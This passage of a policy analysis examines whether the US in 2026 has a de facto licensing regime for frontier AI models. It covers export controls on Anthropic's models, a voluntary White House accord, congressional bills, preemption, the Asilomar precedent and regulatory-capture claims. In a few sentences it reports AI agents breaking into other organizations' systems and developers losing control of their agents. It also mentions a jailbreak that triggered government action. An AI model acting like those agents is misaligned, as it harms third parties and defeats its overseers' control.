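The official was right about the law, since no statute or regulation required OpenAI to wait. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had lost its two newest models in one evening, and OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to think the same could happen to OpenAI.

Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next company to come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. So a senior official told Congress that a company might face export controls for skipping a voluntary review. That statement is stronger evidence of de facto licensing than the delay to GPT-5.6, which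 OpenAI might have accepted to keep good relations.

### The framework nobody has published

On August 3, two days after the deadline in the executive order, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished its framework for reviewing models and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

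The secrecy makes it hard to say how voluntary the review is. The framework might let a company withdraw at any time and release its model. It might also let officials extend the 30 days, or describe what happens to a company that stays out. A small developer not invited to the meetings may not know whether its next model is covered.

The best-documented case since then is OpenAI's Astra, which the administration examined before its release in September. Altman called the process optional. OpenAI released the model two days after rating it Critical, so officials evidently did not delay it long after the rating. Either the review really was voluntary and quick, or OpenAI had already satisfied the officials whose objections it feared.

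The administration also announced a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies in late September, which put some of these dealings in writing.

### The case for calling it licensing

The phrase "AI is licensed now" comes from a passage, quoted in full by Kahn, by Dean Ball, a libertarian writer on AI policy who worked briefly on the subject for the Trump administration in 2025. Ball complains that the requirements keep changing and are secret "even to the administration itself", which works them out as it reacts to events. He adds that such rules will in practice be harsher for organizations the administration dislikes. He also thinks officials use the claim that they aren't regulating AI as an excuse to oppose laws that would limit their power.

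Kahn agreed that the country had a mandatory licensing regime that was "ad hoc and opaque". When he wrote on June 16, the only example was the order against Anthropic, which was thin evidence for a general regime. The evidence became stronger ten days later, with the limits on GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic or starting a policy for the whole industry, and concluded from those limits that it was the latter.

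Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest case that the government in effect licenses AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. He says the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He writes that a program is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that don't go along with it.

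Conner also worries about what a president could do with this power in secret. In his hypothetical examples, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested go ahead. He still wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

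### The case against

A license is a general requirement, and the government has not imposed one. Anthropic released Fable a week after the executive order without asking for permission. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout June, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws that had led to the controls on Fable. Rozenshtein reported at the time that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

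Officials can also point out that an American developer can lawfully launch a model without hearing from them. Conner therefore overstates the case when he writes that the go-ahead for GPT-5.6 formalized a practice of government approval, since the administration did not publish a decision or a standard, or even admit that it had made a decision.

The table compares the three arrangements with the features of a license.

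| | Is release unlawful without permission? | Can officials refuse because of safety? | Can they withdraw permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the June 2 order | No | The order gives them no such power | The order gives them no such power |
| Export letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Yes, for foreign nationals' access to two named models | Yes | Yes |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No | Not formally, but OpenAI waited when they asked | Not formally, but they could have sent an export letter |

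The GPT-5.6 release fits the definition of de facto licensing. OpenAI wanted to launch, officials asked it to wait, and it launched widely after they were satisfied. The evidence that the United States has a de facto licensing system is weaker, because a system would require a settled practice. The public evidence consists of Kessler's threat, one recall, one delayed launch and one quick review of Astra.

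The clearest test would be a company that released a model over officials' objections without penalty. Fable is the nearest example. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw a model and lost the ability to sell it the same week. Other companies will probably remember that while the legal theory behind the letter remains untested.

Ball's point about favoritism is plausible but unproven. The government gave Anthropic an order but only made a request of OpenAI. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. But the two cases also differed in nonpolitical ways, since Fable was already publicly available when Amazon reported the jailbreak, and OpenAI agreed to what officials asked.

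### Did Anthropic ask for this?

Gyges likened the order to Amodei's call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Gyges also argued that Anthropic had for years wanted the government to have such powers, had still wanted this after the change of government, and had probably imagined the rules applying to open-source projects, academics and smaller firms.

Some of this criticism is fair. Anthropic did want officials to have the power to block releases, so it can't object that they might block one it considers safe. A company that campaigns for such a power should expect that people it distrusts will sometimes hold it. But Gyges also wrote that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had never proposed protections for AI developers beyond those of ordinary law. Anthropic's June 10 proposal contained several, such as expedited court review.

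In response to the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June 12 letter met few of those conditions, since it was private, gave no specific reasons and applied to one company. Anthropic also said that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially stop their new releases, because no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

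There is little sign that Anthropic's lobbying produced the letter. Amodei published his essay only two days earlier. The department used a 2018 statute and a kind of letter it had already been sending to chip companies, and it would have had both even if Anthropic had never asked for regulation. Sacks attributed the order to the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. He had accused the company of regulatory capture the year before, so he was unlikely to carry out its wishes.

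Anthropic had more influence on the voluntary review. It says it worked closely with several agencies for ten weeks as they developed the approach in the June 2 order. Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic helped build the process that Kessler later threatened to enforce. But he would have needed export law to enforce it, and officials could have used that law to demand early access to models even without the order.

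### What the safety frameworks contributed

Company safety frameworks played an even smaller part. Anthropic and OpenAI had each judged their safeguards good enough to launch, but officials overruled Anthropic and delayed GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had found that model to be below its Critical threshold. Lutnick's June 26 letter justified the partial return of Mythos by referring to "diversion risks", an export-control term for the risk that goods will reach the wrong people. Nothing known about either decision suggests that officials applied a threshold from a company's framework.

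A weaker link is more plausible. The tests that companies run under their frameworks gave officials findings to react to. Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos Preview set off the discussions that led to the executive order. Without a framework, Anthropic might have found out less about what the model could do, or said less about it. Still, security researchers or criminals would soon have discovered that a widely available model was very good at hacking, and officials might then have reacted with more alarm and less information.

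Sacks was partly right when he feared in May that voluntary reviews would become mandatory. By July, a senior official was threatening companies that skipped them. But this happened because the government already had a coercive power it could use to back the voluntary program. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* says the administration "reached past" its own order to get to export controls. The same could happen with any voluntary program in a field where officials have broad emergency powers, even without company frameworks.

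There is also some evidence that having too few rules led to the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded in May that a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one, but they thought having no process was more dangerous. The White House would then improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Seventeen days later the Commerce Department sent its letter. Trump had signed the order by then, but agencies had not yet designed the review. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise blames the lack of a trusted way to evaluate models and of proportionate remedies. A clear procedure for handling jailbreaks might have led to a new filter within days while Fable stayed on sale.

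After the shutdown, Anthropic made new voluntary commitments while trying to get the government's license requirement lifted. It presented some of them as a continuation of its earlier work with the government, and it might have made them without the requirement. But because the requirement came first, these commitments are a poor example of self-regulation leading to government control, which is the sequence that critics of frameworks describe.

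The episode may still have made a licensing law more attractive to the companies. OpenAI said during the GPT-5.6 preview that it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases", and when Fable returned, Anthropic wrote that rules for the industry should be "codified in strong regulation". Both had already asked for federal legislation before June 12, but the letter gave them a recent and expensive example of what officials can do without a new law.

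## Have voluntary commitments brought binding federal law closer or held it off?

Voluntary commitments have not yet produced a federal safety law for frontier AI, and the latest ones have given opponents of such a law a substitute to cite. AI companies have made joint safety pledges at the White House twice, in July 2023 and September 2026. An executive order made part of the first set compulsory, but the order lasted less than 15 months. The second set is still voluntary, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would go further.

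### Why a pledge can work either way

A voluntary framework can make it easier to pass a law that codifies it. The framework gives legislators the tested methods that METR hoped for, and companies that already follow it have less reason to fight a bill that requires the same thing.

Companies and officials can also use the same framework to argue that no law is needed. Many AI safety advocates fear this effect, called displacement.

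Suppose a developer would need to spend $100 million a year to comply with a proposed safety law, and already spends $90 million under its own framework. The law would add only $10 million to its costs, so the company has little reason to lobby against it. But the law would also add little safety right away. Legislators would mainly gain a guarantee that the company can't quietly cut the $90 million it already spends. How much they value that guarantee depends on how far they trust the company, so a broken promise or a serious accident should make a binding law more likely.

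Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board after it fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a similar argument about the 2026 pledges. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that the only way to reduce AI's harms was through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". All three argue that pledges are inadequate, but they don't show that pledges stop laws from passing, which is a separate claim and harder to prove.

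Voluntary commitments could also bring some binding rules closer while holding off stricter ones. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the heaviest ones failed. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit the duty to be able to shut down a model, one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. So bills may pass easily when they require only what companies already do, and meet resistance when they go further.

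Another explanation for that pattern is that companies lobby hardest against whatever costs them most, with or without a framework. The pattern also has an exception in Illinois, where the legislature required outside audits. But if it holds in Congress, voluntary frameworks would make a transparency law more likely without making licensing much more likely.

### The pledges of July 2023

Seven companies made the first set of pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers before release, with help from outsiders. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called the pledges a critical step and said that President Biden would develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation.

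The order came 14 weeks later. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and report the results of their safety tests. This turned a voluntary promise to test into a legal duty to report, which is codification, though at one of the lowest steps on the scale. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Congress never passed the legislation.

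The White House was already working on the order when it announced the pledges, so it may have planned both together and used the pledges as an interim measure. The pledges may still have helped bring about the order by showing that the largest developers could accept testing. They came two months before the first scaling policy, so company frameworks played no part at this early stage.

A president can quickly turn a pledge into a rule, but as the order's short life shows, the next president can cancel it just as quickly.

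### What six companies signed in September 2026

On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump signed a new set of commitments with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House was under pressure after accidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good.

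The signed text of the agreement is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and officials now mostly call it the Accord. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, and Trump told federal agencies to use it in place of "AI" through an executive order he signed the same day. That order is separate from the Accord, as the headline of Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) indicates.

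The Joint Commitment has four layers of controls and no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, and their close match to the four layers confirms that the Accord and the Joint Commitment are the same set of promises. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place at the December meeting.

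| Layer in the Joint Commitment | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment | Announce a roadmap for the controls | December 31, 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards for them in place | January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
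| An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditors will presumably check. They have set no date for the auditors to finish. The board deadline is softer than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by January 31. A committee that met on that date could be reviewing compliance with standards adopted the same day.

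The auditor's job is also narrow, because it assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A company could pass with weak controls if they worked as intended. The same is true of Illinois's audit, although Illinois can at least seek a fine if the company skips it. On the eight-step scale, the Joint Commitment is a voluntary promise (step one) of an independent audit (step five).

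Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission may matter because the FTC can bring deception claims over broken public promises. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force, so the administration has at least one official who knows how to use that power.

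### Did the Joint Commitment take the place of a law?

Officials presented the industry accord as an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing" by developers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

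House Speaker Mike Johnson, who appeared with Trump and the executives that day, said technology had overtaken an earlier House AI task force's legislative proposals and that agreement on new ones was "elusive". Duball calls the pledges a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose.

The signers wrote in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though only "over time", and that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters, "this is a start", but he may have meant the start of more voluntary work, since his company is spending heavily to oppose state regulation. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but didn't say who would sit on it or what it could do.

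The events of September 29 are good evidence that officials use voluntary commitments as an argument against legislating, but much weaker evidence that the commitments changed anyone's mind. Before anyone signed, Trump already opposed new rules for AI developers and Congress was already deadlocked. If the companies had refused to sign, the most likely result that autumn would have been neither a commitment nor a law.

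A stronger argument that voluntary commitments have held off binding federal law would need an example of a legislator who stopped supporting a bill because of the companies' promises, and no such example is known.

The Joint Commitment could still affect the next Congress. By February, legislators will know whether the companies met the deadlines. If the companies missed any, supporters of a law can argue that companies break even signed promises to a president. If they met them all, opponents can argue that voluntary commitments work, and supporters can argue that a mandate would add almost no burden.

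### The bills before Congress

The main federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from mandatory reporting to an outright ban, and most would not require permission to release a model.

| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Place on the eight-step scale | Would a model need permission? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025) | Take part in a federal testing program and provide information on request | Reporting to the state (2), with government testing in place of an independent audit (5) | No, but releasing a model without taking part would be unlawful | Introduced, not passed |
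| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), which grew out of the Obernolte-Trahan draft | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; report incidents; for the largest, hire licensed verifiers | Steps 2, 3 and 5, and part of a conduct duty (6) | No, though the verifiers would need a license | Introduced, not passed |
| Bill on access before release (September 2026) | Provide access to a model 45 days before release | Closest to an audit (5) | Not because of the access duty alone | Blocked in the Senate |
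| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) | Stop work on superintelligent AI and on systems with certain warning signs | Stricter than a license (8) for the systems it covers | No permission would be available for banned systems | Introduced, not passed |

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body in 2023, but their 2025 bill is less restrictive. The Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the tests went badly. A developer that released such a model without taking part in the testing would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, a thousand times the daily penalty for failing to register in New York.

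Yet the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department use what it learned from the bill's testing program to propose a permanent system of federal oversight, with options that could go as far as nationalization. Critics looking for the first stage of a licensing regime have better evidence in this bill than in any company's framework. But the testing program would belong to the government, not the companies, and Congress would still have to vote on the permanent system.

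The FRONTIER Act draws much more on company practice. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in early June, the same week that OpenAI published its blueprint. On July 23, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of that broader plan. It has six sponsors, three from each party. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework covering risk thresholds, assessments, the security of model weights, incidents and release decisions. The three state laws contain the same core duty, which originated in company policies.

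The bill would also require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers to continually assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Those requirements would close the biggest gap in the state laws, which largely let each company decide what its framework promises.

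They would also create the most realistic path from a framework law to a license. The department could perhaps require every framework to commit the company to holding back a model until its verifier approves it. Developers would then need a private firm's permission for each release, as they would have under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, and Congress would not have voted on the change. The department could also adjust the threshold of 10^26 operations by rule, which could extend the duty to smaller models.

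Developers could challenge such a rule. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the department would need fairly plain words in the act to support a veto over releases. Congress could also settle the matter in advance by writing that nothing in the act lets the department require approval, and critics worried about escalation have good reason to ask for that provision.

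The FRONTIER Act predates the Joint Commitment by nearly ten weeks, and both rely on company controls and outside checks. The dates suggest that the bill may have influenced the pledge, with companies promising part of what the bill already proposed. Companies often do this when they expect regulation, and it can serve either to prepare for a law or to head it off. If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act in 2027, it will look as though a voluntary pledge became law, even though the bill came first.

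On the day of the signing, Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill that would have required access to models 45 days before release, compared with 30 days in Trump's voluntary review. The requirement would amount to a license only if officials could extend the period until they were satisfied. Otherwise, it would be a compulsory inspection with a waiting period.

Cruz had led the Senate's 2025 effort to stop states from enforcing AI laws. His objection therefore fits what he already believed and is poor evidence that the Joint Commitment displaced the bill. One senator's objection is also weak evidence of how a majority would have voted.

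The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, shows that some legislators rely little on company frameworks. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, reported in November that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Company frameworks are based on the assumption that developers may keep building more powerful models if their safeguards keep pace. Sanders and Casar reject that assumption, so they are unlikely to have used the frameworks as a template.

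This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Preemption, or who gets to regulate

Much of the federal debate about AI has been over preemption, Congress's power to override state laws. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. A ceiling could bring in binding federal rules and still leave developers with fewer duties than before. For instance, if Congress required developers only to publish frameworks and barred states from going further, it would override Illinois's audit requirement and New York's registration requirement.

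The first attempts at preemption offered the states nothing in exchange. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Hawley was among the Republicans who fought it. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed.

The administration then tried to discourage state laws without going through Congress. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

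In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a light national framework for AI, mainly to override existing and future state laws. This complicates Duball's remark that Trump opposes federal legislation, since Trump's objection is to strict federal rules for developers.

A law that overrides the states may therefore need real safety duties to pass, because almost everyone voted against the version without any. Company frameworks are an obvious source for those duties. They give Republicans who want preemption something to offer Democrats who want safety rules, with little extra burden on the largest developers. Congress is most likely to codify the frameworks through this kind of trade. CSIS also thinks the modest state laws could be a model for a federal one.

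Some opponents of licensing would accept that bargain. Londono (2026) called for one federal law to replace the patchwork of state ones when responding, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, to a frontier AI plan from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Four days later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) described the companies' voluntary pledges as "in many ways a positive step". He evidently saw no conflict between self-regulation and the right kind of federal law.

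Preemption would change the odds of licensing in two ways. A federal ceiling below licensing would stop any state from requiring a license. But it would also give Congress and one federal agency control of the whole subject, so a single amendment passed in the weeks after a disaster could create a license requirement for the entire country. A developer that fears licensing has to decide whether the small risk of a license in each of 50 states is worse than the larger risk of a national one.

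### What happened after Asilomar

Biologists went through a similar sequence in the 1970s, after they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that involved DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

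In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Laboratories had to contain riskier experiments more securely, and some experiments were too dangerous to do at all. AI safety frameworks have much the same structure. Anthropic loosely modeled the levels in its first scaling policy on laboratory biosafety levels.

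The voluntary pause led to binding rules within two years of the letter in *Science*. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. They set four levels of physical containment, made universities set up review committees, banned a few experiments and required prior approval for others. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their NIH funding.

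This supports the stepping-stone argument, but the NIH could impose these conditions because it was funding the work. The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money.

Congress considered closing that gap in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research and license laboratories, and other members wrote rival bills that differed on whether cities and states could set stricter rules. None passed. Scientists lobbied against the bills, arguing that the NIH guidelines already worked. New studies also suggested that the weakened bacteria used in most experiments could not easily become dangerous outside the laboratory. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn, and the NIH soon began to relax its guidelines.

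Self-regulation therefore had opposite effects at different levels of government. The scientists' precautions became binding conditions on federal grants, and those conditions then helped defeat a national licensing law. It is hard to say how much they helped, because the evidence of danger was weakening at the same time, and that alone might have defeated the bills.

Companies did need permission to sell products made with the technique, but under laws that already existed. In 1982, the FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria under the same drug law that applied to every other medicine. The Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic in June 2026 was similar in one respect, since officials again relied on a power they already had.

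The graded precautions, the bills in Congress and the dispute over local rules all have close counterparts in AI today, but the government's leverage does not. Frontier developers get most of their money from customers and investors, so the federal government can't turn their frameworks into binding conditions just by attaching them to grants. It could attach them to government contracts, but a developer could decline those and still sell to everyone else.

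Competition is also much stronger now. In 1974 the leading researchers could agree to a pause because most worked at universities and had little to lose but time. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause partly because it expected less careful rivals to carry on.

The most important difference from recombinant DNA is that the evidence of danger from AI has grown. By 1977 biologists had done years of recombinant DNA experiments without a known accident. As fear faded, it became easy for Congress to leave the research to the NIH. In 2026 AI developers reported models that could find and exploit serious software flaws, and then lost control of some of their own agents. Legislators who return to AI in 2027 will find it harder to argue that the risk turned out to be smaller than people thought.

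Because the 1977 bills failed, local rules also stayed in place. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had passed its own recombinant DNA ordinance that February, based largely on the NIH guidelines. The city later required laboratories, including those of private companies, to get a permit, and it still does. The scientists' voluntary precautions therefore eventually led to a license in one city, although Congress never created a national one. Many biotechnology companies nevertheless settled in Cambridge.

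## Would licensing favor the companies that wrote the frameworks?

Licensing would probably help the largest AI developers against challengers big enough to need a license. It would have little effect on small startups, because most recent American proposals exempt them. The large developers might still lose overall, since they would have to wait for approval too, and several of them or their leaders have spent heavily to fight much weaker rules.

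### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often seek regulation because it can keep new rivals out. Companies that gain from a rule have a lot at stake and lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. Once a licensing agency exists, its staff deal constantly with the companies that hold licenses and rarely hear from companies that never got started.

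AI seems especially open to this problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to rapid innovation, a few very rich companies, and officials who know much less than the industry and turn to it for expertise. If only the leading companies can explain how to test a model for biological dangers, the agency's tests will probably look like theirs, even without bribery.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that such rules also attract respectable supporters. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. When the argument is applied to AI licensing, safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers.

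In March 2026, David Sacks said Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", but he conceded that its motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Anthropic did support export controls on chips, which work through licenses. But the state laws it had backed for models required disclosure and, in Illinois, audits, not permission.

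Airlines give critics a good historical example. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Applicants had to show that the public needed their service, and existing airlines could dispute that need.

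Congress deregulated the airline industry in 1978, and newcomers such as People Express soon entered. They still needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, so the need for permission alone had not kept them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board had been able to refuse an airline for reasons unrelated to safety, but none of the main AI proposals would let an official reject a model because the market already has enough. A safety agency could still set needlessly expensive standards that suit the incumbents, but it would have to defend them as safety measures.

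### The same cost for companies of different sizes

As an invented example, suppose that complying with a license costs any developer $10 million a year for testing staff, lawyers and an outside evaluator.

| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | $20 million | 50% |
| Challenger at a $500 million threshold | $500 million | 2% |
| Large developer | $10 billion | 0.1% |

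Without an exemption, the startup pays a share of its revenue 500 times as large as the large developer does. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million removes the startup's cost, but the challenger still pays a share 20 times as large as the large developer's.

The threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it, as Americans for Prosperity warned in 2023. With a 10% profit margin, a company with $499 million in revenue earns $49.9 million. Once it has to pay the $10 million, it needs about $599 million in revenue to earn the same profit. That could deter a slow-growing company, but one that doubles its revenue every year would grow from $499 million to $599 million in about three months.

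Waiting for a license could cost a challenger far more than complying with the rules. An incumbent can keep selling its current model while an agency reviews its next one. A new laboratory that spends $1 billion a year and has nothing else to sell would spend about $840 million during a review of 10.1 months, the FDA's median for a standard drug application in 2018. Disclosure rules and yearly audits don't impose this delay, so the claim that rules help incumbents is much stronger for licensing than for the state laws that Anthropic supported.

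Licensing delays would also hurt incumbents. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, saying that a leading model earns high margins only until competitors catch up, and that "every week of delay" cuts into that period. If that period lasts 26 weeks, a 30-day wait uses up about a sixth of it. A rule that delayed all the leading developers equally might not change their ranking, but it would let companies outside the rule catch up. Licensing therefore protects the leaders only if it also covers their closest challengers.

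### Who the thresholds spare

Anthropic praised California's SB 53 for "exempting smaller companies from unnecessary regulatory burdens" when it endorsed the law. The revenue threshold in its own proposals has risen, which favors smaller companies. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested covering developers with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. In June 2026 the company proposed $500 million in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or $1 billion in research spending.

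These exemptions answer the objection in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing, because Anthropic's proposal would require only those companies to pay for it.

The security researcher Niels Provos makes a better argument in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026). He accepts that the threshold spares small laboratories, but says it applies to a well-funded challenger just when that challenger becomes a credible threat. The challenger could meet the spending test before it has sold anything, and would then have to build the kind of safety operation that Anthropic already pays for. Anthropic says it may make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities as training gets cheaper, which Provos reads as a plan to cover more companies over time.

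The cost of compliance alone is unlikely to stop such a challenger. In the illustration, $10 million would be at most 1% of its research budget. Anthropic would gain little over OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because they have safety frameworks and testing teams too. Provos's argument is stronger if the agency can delay a release or refuse it on vague grounds, since a company can't budget for that.

Sacks has focused on the compute threshold. In October, he wrote about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30, he added that the threshold of 10^25 operations was about one-hundredth of the level of leading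 models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

He is right that a training run of 10^25 operations is no longer at the frontier. On chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, such a run costs about $14 million. But Anthropic's June proposal also has the revenue and spending test, and if the bill keeps that test, the bill will exempt most startups, however large their models. The hard case is a company that earns $600 million from a coding tool and trains a modest model. It would have to file the same reports as developers whose models took 100 times as much computing. Legislators could exempt it by raising the compute threshold, but they would then miss more of the dangerous models that developers train efficiently.

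### "A DMV for AI"

Vice President JD Vance suggested in a February 2025 speech in Paris that AI companies want rules in order to hurt competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. After Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic that October, Amodei replied that startups were among the company's most important customers and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". His argument gives Anthropic a good reason not to hurt startups that buy Claude, but it doesn't apply to startups that train competing models.

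The argument resumed in August 2026 on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks cohosts. Kahn (2026) describes the dispute in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the alleged remark hubristic and again accused Amodei of regulatory capture, that is, of using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

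Amodei answered on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, and he gave several examples:

- SB 53 and SB 1047 exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or training cost.
- The government testing that Anthropic supports would be more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones.
- Anthropic's preferred version of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" would limit the pace of the very best models but leave developers who were catching up alone.

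He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing. In his view, fair institutions can spread power out, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

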